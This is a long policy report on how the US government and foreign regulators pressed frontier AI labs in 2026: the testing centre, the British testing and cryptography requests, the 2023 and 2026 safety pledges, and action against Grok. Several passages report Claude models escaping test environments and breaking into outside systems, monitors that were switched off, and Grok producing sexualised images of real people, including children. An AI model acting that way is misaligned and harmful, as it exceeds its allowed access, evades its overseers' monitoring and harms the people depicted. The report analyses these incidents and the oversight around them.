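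The White House has also become more involved in running the centre. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help run it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

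*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the debate over the centre's informal reporting to a White House office, which two former officials described in November. Critics fear the White House could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

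Both effects are possible, and the centre does need money. But an informal reporting line makes its findings harder to trust, because a lab's relations with the White House might influence whether a report is favourable. Cairncross took part in the calls with Amodei before the June order, so one of the people due to supervise the testers has helped to punish a lab. Published reports would let outsiders check for bias, but the centre has stopped issuing them, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

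### What labs will tell the government

Labs usually learn about their models' weaknesses before anyone else, so safety depends partly on whether they report them. The June order gave them reasons to say less. Anthropic had publicly written that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that people would find some jailbreaks, and it had warned about Mythos's abilities. Security researcher Peter Girnus, whom Kahn quotes, thought the warnings about Mythos had invited the order, because if a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with officials.

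Amazon's role could also make labs wary of outside testers. A lab that gives a partner early access now has to consider that the partner may report its findings to the Treasury before the lab has time to fix the problem.

Fear of an order like the June one can also lead a lab to hide a weakness it finds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting the weakness carries a 40% chance of an order, while staying silent carries a 25% chance that outsiders discover it and an order follows. A lab that wants only to avoid an order will stay silent. If the government promises time to fix anything a lab reports itself, and this cuts the risk from reporting to 5%, the same lab will report.

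The voluntary review could offer that protection, because a lab that reports a weakness before release can fix it without switching off a product people are using. It does not yet do so reliably. Anthropic went through pre-release testing, and officials still gave it only hours to respond when Amazon found a weakness. Giving labs time to fix weaknesses, as the security leaders requested, would address this directly.

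At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Lutnick had reserved the right to bring back the controls a month earlier, so the disclosure is some evidence against the strongest warnings that labs would go silent after the June order. The evidence is limited because Anthropic had just promised to share more with the government, and nobody outside the labs knows what they have withheld.

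## Requests to withhold models from British testers and pause cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026 two US security offices privately asked frontier labs to limit work they had been free to do. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the government, asked labs to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret. Neither office published a legal order, and the public learned of both requests from people who spoke to reporters.

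### What British testers did with early access

Leading labs have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). AISI staff measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards.

OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of the reports had led to fixes. Anthropic wrote the same month that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had redesigned part of its safeguards in response.

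AISI, which the White House was asking the labs to keep waiting, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart.

### The September request and Mythos 5.1

Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

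The senior official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable concern about a model that is good at finding software flaws, because some of those flaws will be in American networks. But unlike a public release, a test by a close ally's government adds little risk unless the model or the findings leak. The official also gave a reason unrelated to security: "Because they're American companies".

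The same official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. British and American testers both examined Claude Fable 5 before its release in June, so any policy in force then must have left time for British tests.

Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to AISI. According to Stan, Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to selected American organisations and working with the government to widen access, including to international partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two times within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it is not publicly known whether the company withheld a model.

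Anthropic had given AISI earlier models by choice, so it probably did not want to end the arrangement. But the September request may not have been the only cause. As Constantin reported in July, the government was already approving the lists of partners that could use the labs' cybersecurity models. If Anthropic thought those approvals covered AISI, it would have needed permission to share Mythos 5.1 even without a separate request.

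AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to the model. The institute could do little more because it had no legal right to test an American company's product.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that labs could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the story but had no comment from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and wrote that the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. Nobody has publicly explained the reversal or confirmed that AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

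The interruption probably did little direct harm. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so a weakness that AISI might have caught would have reached few people. The same delay before a public release would be much more dangerous. Washington dropped this request, but labs and British officials now know that it can suspend AISI's access by asking privately, and it could easily do so again.

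### What alarmed the NSA

In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing its models' attacks on cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two, neither of which affected systems in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Claude did that research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other was a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The simplified version scrambles data in seven rounds instead of the ten in full AES-128. Researchers attack such versions to estimate the full cipher's security margin.

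*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. A mathematical attack is especially hard to keep secret because it may fit in a few pages, whereas a model's weights fill an enormous file. A thief may also be able to learn the attack from a single researcher who talks too freely.

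The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, weeks after the NSA made it.

### Whether the labs paused

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods built to resist quantum computers.

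The companies announced several precautions:

- they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models;
- they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries;
- they were adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography;
- they were bringing forward their own move to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

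The statement also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the labs accepted the NSA's concern about secrecy but refused to stop the research. VandeHei wrote the next day that it was unclear whether all the labs had paused.

Two people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had more or less stopped in November. The sources were anonymous, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters.

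The joint statement does not contradict this account. It does not mention a pause, but that is weak evidence that nobody paused, because the companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) also reports that the companies and the administration coordinated their statements that day to calm the public after a week of alarming warnings.

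Anthropic released a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum encryption on 30 November, during the reported pause. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Anthropic may have finished the research before October, or the pause may have covered only the encryption people use today.

The NSA's request probably explains the pause in research better than it explains the other precautions. Cryptographers commonly keep a serious weakness quiet while users of the affected system prepare a fix, and the labs had reported theirs without being forced to. The pause is harder to explain without the request, because the companies' statement cited an argument against stopping the research and didn't mention the pause.

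### The dispute over slowing the research

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries, since the people who run affected systems need time to respond, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

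Her argument is strong over several years but weaker over several months. A software company can often fix an ordinary flaw within days, but replacing a widely used form of encryption means changing a huge number of programs and devices. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later. A discovery therefore creates a danger long before defenders can remove it. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, need until 2027 to move their own systems.

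A pause can allow time for that work, but only if nobody else makes the same discovery. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography and Chinese labs pursue the same research, a pause of much more than three months would let them find the weaknesses first. Both conditions are uncertain. A pause also leaves less for a spy to steal, a benefit Soghoian's objection does not cover.

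The pause could also interfere with pre-release testing. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they say they test cryptographic ability to learn what a model can do before they release it. A lab can only find out whether a model can break a cipher by having it try, so a complete halt would leave the lab less certain about one of the most dangerous abilities its next model might have. The NSA's idea of a small, closely guarded team handles this problem better, because the tests could continue while few people saw the results.

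The agency is considering stricter rules. According to Geo News, these could include requiring government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limiting commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses, and showing the NSA any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements. A clearance rule could shut out many of the labs' foreign experts, and one source said some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own classified work.

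Giving the NSA a first look also creates a conflict of interest. The agency both protects American systems and breaks other people's codes, so it may prefer to keep some weaknesses secret and use them. In this case it did warn the public. On 2 December it called for faster upgrades to post-quantum encryption, sooner than the labs had expected, and eight large technology companies supported this.

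### Why private requests were enough

| | British testing | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Office of the National Cyber Director | NSA |
| Effect on safety | Less outside testing before release | Fewer discoveries to leak or steal, but perhaps less testing |
| What the labs did | Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1; OpenAI's response is unknown | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reportedly paused |
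| Current state | Reportedly reversed by 11 October | Reportedly still paused in early December |

Anthropic appears to have done what officials wanted both when this reduced outside scrutiny and when it increased caution, so the requests' effects on safety do not explain its compliance very well.

The labs probably complied partly because the requests put little revenue at risk. Neither request required a lab to withdraw a product from paying customers, and few customers buy a chatbot for its ability to break ciphers. The labs may also have agreed with the NSA to some extent. Sam Altman said on a podcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case, and that who sees such work, and when, was a decision "that the government correctly has decided they get to make." Altman may well believe this, but he would have reason to say it even if he didn't, because his company needs officials' goodwill.

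The June export order may also have made these requests more persuasive, though this is an inference, since nobody at the labs has publicly said so. It is most plausible for Anthropic and the British testers. The order had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and officials had kept the power to reimpose it, so Anthropic would have risked another ban by sharing Mythos 5.1 with AISI against officials' wishes.

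The inference is weaker for the cryptography pause. OpenAI and Google reportedly paused too, and neither had received such an order. The labs had also raised the problem with the government themselves. But they had other reasons to fear refusing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after largely secret reviews. A lab that expects officials to review its next model has a reason to grant a small request now, whether or not anyone mentions the June order.

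## Safety pledges signed at the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies have twice made safety promises at the White House. In July 2023 they promised the Biden administration that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and publish more about them. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised to monitor their own models and bring in outside auditors. Neither set of promises includes a penalty for breaking them. But unlike the private requests about British testers and cryptography, the promises are public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies did.

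### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe eight commitments:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, and have outsiders do the same, covering risks such as hacking, biological weapons and models that act beyond human control;
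- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, including from their own staff;
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests;
- study harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use AI on large problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students and workers benefit from it.

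The July version covered only models more powerful than every model then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore keep the pledge without changing the products it already sold, and a company well behind the leaders might never have built a model the pledge covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

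Officials could threaten the companies with little besides future regulation, because Congress had passed no law requiring safety tests for AI models. The White House said it would "take decisive action to keep Americans safe", and the companies agreed to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. By signing, a company could appear responsible next to the president and perhaps persuade officials that strict rules were unnecessary. The threat was partly real, since in October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests.

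### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned each of 30 phrases from the commitments into a yes-or-no question. The commitment on harms to society, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They looked for answers in documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find pages they might have missed. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase described.

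The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple came last with 13% (four points). Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The published average implies that the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged just over half of the available points, meaning they had published evidence for only about half of what they had promised on security.

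A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The study measures what companies disclosed, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to disclose anything. A lab may have good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, because the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also point out that some signatories mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

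The scores can also overstate a company's efforts, because a small reward scheme earns the same point as a large one on a yes-or-no question. And they don't measure whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do this kind of testing. The companies that signed first scored higher, but they had also invested the most in safety beforehand.

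Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House created no way to monitor what companies did. They suggest that signatories of any future pledge publish a report after about six months, listing what they did under each promise and especially what they would not have done without the pledge.

### After the change of administration

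Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes an administration that spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety work. Nobody cancelled the companies' commitments, but the officials who had promised to remind them of those commitments were gone.

The labs still did some of what they had promised. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to work with the US government's testing centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, on safety research and testing (Wccftech's *Sovereign AI plays officially arrive*), and both were still giving it models in 2026. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the same centre on 5 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*, 2026). By then the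 Trump administration also wanted to see powerful models early, so these agreements are better evidence of its interest in the models' hacking abilities than of the labs' loyalty to promises made to Biden.

Companies had more freedom where nobody in government was making requests. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training. That promise was not one of the eight commitments, but like them, it could be changed by the company alone.

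### How the 2026 accord came about

By September 2026 Trump had political reasons to be seen doing something about AI safety. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had reported a testing incident of its own, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Many communities also opposed new data centres, and congressional elections were five weeks away, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

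The idea for the accord came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where Zuckerberg discussed it with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, who was sitting next to him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent a draft to other guests before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, reported that Politico's sources confirmed this account, and that two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped to shape the text.

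Trump chose the occasion and brought the executives together, but one of the companies that would have to keep the promises wrote the first draft.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI) with the leaders of six companies: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments.

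Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were both at the lunch. The accord is weaker without the two companies, because both train their own models and sell other labs' models to businesses.

### The four layers

The accord is one page long, plus signatures. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models promises four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full:

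1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls.
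4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is roughly how banks and other large companies organise financial controls. The Hugging Face attack shows why it could be useful in AI. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests involved, which was a failure of the first layer. A team whose only job was to check the monitors might have noticed. An auditor could also have caught the gap if the audit had covered internal tests as well as finished products. A board committee that received every team's reports might have connected the early warning signs.

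The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share good practice. But the four layers leave out several subjects that the 2023 commitments covered, including protecting model weights, publishing test results and sharing information with the government. These omissions matter because companies could show less on weight security than on any other commitment, and Wang and colleagues could not have measured anything without published results.

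### Three descriptions of one page

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Amodei was more cautious, calling the accord only "a start". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports him saying that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

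Amodei and Sacks disagree about whether the accord is a first step towards law or a replacement for it. Either reading fits the text, which says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump's other remarks that day favoured Sacks's view. He promised never to "stifle" AI's growth and said the government would not support calls for guardrails. Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

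If companies believe no law is coming, they have less reason to keep a voluntary promise in order to avoid one. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks. But the administration can punish a lab without a new law, as it did twice to Anthropic in 2026.

### The December deadlines

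The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December, officials from the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
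| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day, a journalist will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have to explain why. Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

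But the deadlines cover only the hiring of an auditor and set no date for finishing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and wait a year for the first report. None of the deadlines requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, and there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

The board review is a softer commitment than some reports suggest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" an independent committee meet by 31 January. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's, instead describes a promise to set up the committees by then. It also notes that the "critical areas" the internal controls must cover are not yet fully defined.

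The companies also did not agree on what counts as a good audit. Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", which they can be without being good enough. If a lab designs a monitor to catch one in ten of its models' attempts to break out of a test, and the monitor does so, a narrow audit would pass it. A better audit would assess how many attempts the monitor should catch, but for that the auditor needs a standard that the lab did not write alone.

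The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who expects to be replaced after a critical report has a reason to be lenient. A professional auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly so that careless firms cannot undercut careful ones. The writer would benefit from such rules, but the problem is familiar in financial auditing, where the law sets standards for auditors of public companies.

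The promises carry no penalties, but they could still have legal consequences. California is suing OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. A lab that publicly announced a control and never built it could face a similar claim, although the accord's vague wording would make that claim harder to prove.

The people supervising the accord have other ways to pressure a lab. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice-chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic in March. Anthropic might reasonably worry that missing a voluntary deadline would count against it in its other dealings with the government.

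### What the accord adds

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing, or had previously committed to do, some of what they promised. The table compares the four layers with earlier practice.

| Promise | Before the accord | What could be new |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Five signatories promised in 2023 to test for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and xAI made similar promises in Seoul in 2024 | A specific promise that models will not break into outside systems |
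| Internal checking team | The 2023 commitments had no equivalent | People whose job is to find controls that are switched off or do not work |
| Outside auditor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had agreements with US government testers | Checks on a lab's procedures as well as its models |
| Board committee | OpenAI had one from 2024 | Independent directors who review safety at the other companies |

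The fourth layer adds almost nothing for OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release. The company's binding terms with California and Delaware protect that power better than a voluntary accord could. The second layer could add more, since OpenAI no longer has its Preparedness team.

Anthropic already had a written policy on catastrophic risks, filters on its models and regular tests by outsiders. The four incidents it reported suggest that its controls on test environments were weaker than its controls on products. The first layer covers both. Anthropic had its own reason to fix this before the accord, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and another incident would have been too damaging.

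When Google and xAI signed the pledge, their government testing agreements were less than five months old. Testing and auditing check different things, so a lab can do well in one and badly in the other. A government tester might try to get Grok, xAI's model, to help plan a cyberattack, while an auditor would check whether xAI had acted on the results.

The accord could make the most difference at Meta, xAI and Nvidia, if they keep it. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI low safety grades in 2025, and Meta and Nvidia could show nothing on weight security in the 2023 study. But Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, so a promise about training and deploying frontier models covers only a small part of its business. The accord also does not clearly let the new board committees stop a release. They must "ensure" that the company fixes problems, which could mean halting a model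 or asking for another report.

The outside audit is probably the most valuable promise, because no signatory is known to have had an independent auditor regularly check all its safety controls. It is also the easiest to fulfil in name only. None of the deadlines had arrived by early December, so nobody can yet say whether the companies will choose thorough audits or superficial ones.

### Donations and self-policing

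Companies also influence the officials who are supposed to press them. The Straits Times reported that some of the biggest individual gifts in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it a combined $25 million. Nine months into 2026, Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. On the day of the signing, Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Meta were also listed as sponsors of a government chatbot's launch.

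The companies also influenced earlier decisions. In May 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on early government access to new models. The version he signed on 2 June cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the resulting policy as relying on cooperation from developers and setting no mandatory safety requirements.

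None of this proves that donations bought a gentler policy, because Trump and Sacks favoured light regulation for their own reasons, including competition with China. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, citing Politico, describes three camps among officials. Sacks wanted to protect innovation, Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits on models such as Mythos, and Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. The June order mostly followed Wiles and Bessent's approach.

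Weeks after the June order, officials got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so the Brockmans' money did not protect the company from every demand. Anthropic, whose chief executive many of Trump's supporters disliked, signed the accord on the same terms as everyone else.

The companies also want different things from Washington. Anthropic had asked for binding rules that applied equally to every lab, and Amodei was calling for slower development in the weeks before the lunch. Zuckerberg's draft had no deadlines, no penalties and no power for the government to stop a release, probably in large part because it had to be something Amodei, Musk and Huang could all sign within days. The attorneys general of California and Delaware got more from OpenAI in 2025, but they had a year to negotiate and could have gone to court.

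## Grok, Telegram and OpenAI under pressure from other governments

Most frontier labs are American, but other countries can fine a lab that does business there, block its product, or arrest its leaders if they visit. In 2024 France arrested Pavel Durov of the messaging service Telegram. In early 2026 regulators in Europe and Asia pressed Elon Musk's xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, and Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI about a mass shooter's ChatGPT account. All three companies made concessions within about a month, although Grok continued to produce some of the images.

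### How Grok came to undress people

Grok is available as a public account on the social network X, an assistant inside X, and a separate app and website. In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photographs and asking the public account to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok posted the altered picture in a reply that the victim and everyone else could see.

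The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women. Some victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a campaign group's estimate, based on a sample, of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

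xAI had put few people in charge of preventing this. Vergnolle cites internal documents that reportedly show a safety team of two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok was heading for an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### Three responses in two weeks

| Dates in 2026 | What governments did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 January | Paris prosecutors added the images to an existing inquiry into X; India gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | Warned users not to make illegal content |
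| 5 to 9 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, told X to explain itself by 9 January | Limited the public account's image tool to paying subscribers |
| 10 to 15 January | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Ofcom opened a formal investigation | Stopped the public account from putting real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January to 3 February | The European Commission opened a case; French police searched X's Paris office | Denied wrongdoing |

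X first put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Despite the warning, Grok was still sexualising pictures of famous women and minors, according to Jaruszewski's 7 January report, *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (2026).

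The second response let fewer people make the images in public, but anyone willing to pay still could. The British prime minister's office complained that X had made creating unlawful images a premium service.

X announced the third on the night of 14 January. It barred the public account, including for paying subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also used geoblocking, which disables a feature based on the user's location, in countries where making such images is illegal. Ofcom called this "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open.

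### What the restrictions left open

The third restriction had gaps from the first day. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that it reportedly covered the public account but not the assistant inside X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Grok still produced sexualised images even when they said the person shown had not consented. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests, so the problem was technically solvable.

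By then the public account had mostly stopped posting such pictures. This helped victims, because an image made in private usually hurts its subject less than one posted under the subject's own photograph. But users could still make the pictures in private and post them themselves.

Governments very likely caused the restrictions, though they can't be attributed to any single government. X imposed restrictions on the day of Ofcom's deadline, and again within days of the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks. California's attorney general also opened an investigation on 14 January. The geoblocking is the best evidence of government influence, because a company acting on its own view of the harm would have had no reason to limit the restrictions by location. Musk said that Grok's principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state".

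xAI's view of who was to blame did not change much. In July it sued a user whom it accused of getting round Grok's safeguards to make illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026).

### Fast blocks and slow investigations

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok first and negotiated afterwards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised more safeguards. The two governments got a quick response because they could block Grok without having to prove a breach. A government could use the same power to block a chatbot for criticising it.

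Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site (Ofcom, 2026). It must first gather evidence, publish a provisional finding and let the company reply. By mid-October, nine months after opening the investigation, it had made no provisional finding.

British law also limits whom Ofcom can investigate. It treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but the law firm Katten explains that it exempts chatbots that users can talk to only one-on-one, that do not search several websites or databases, and that cannot generate pornography. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that it could not include xAI in the investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore covers X, where people spread the images, but not xAI, which built the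 tool.

Ofcom staff also found that some accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and X fixed the fault as soon as they raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that in October the regulator dropped the child-safety part of the case to concentrate on illegal content. The fault was unrelated to Grok, but the episode shows that X will readily make a narrow change that requires little effort.

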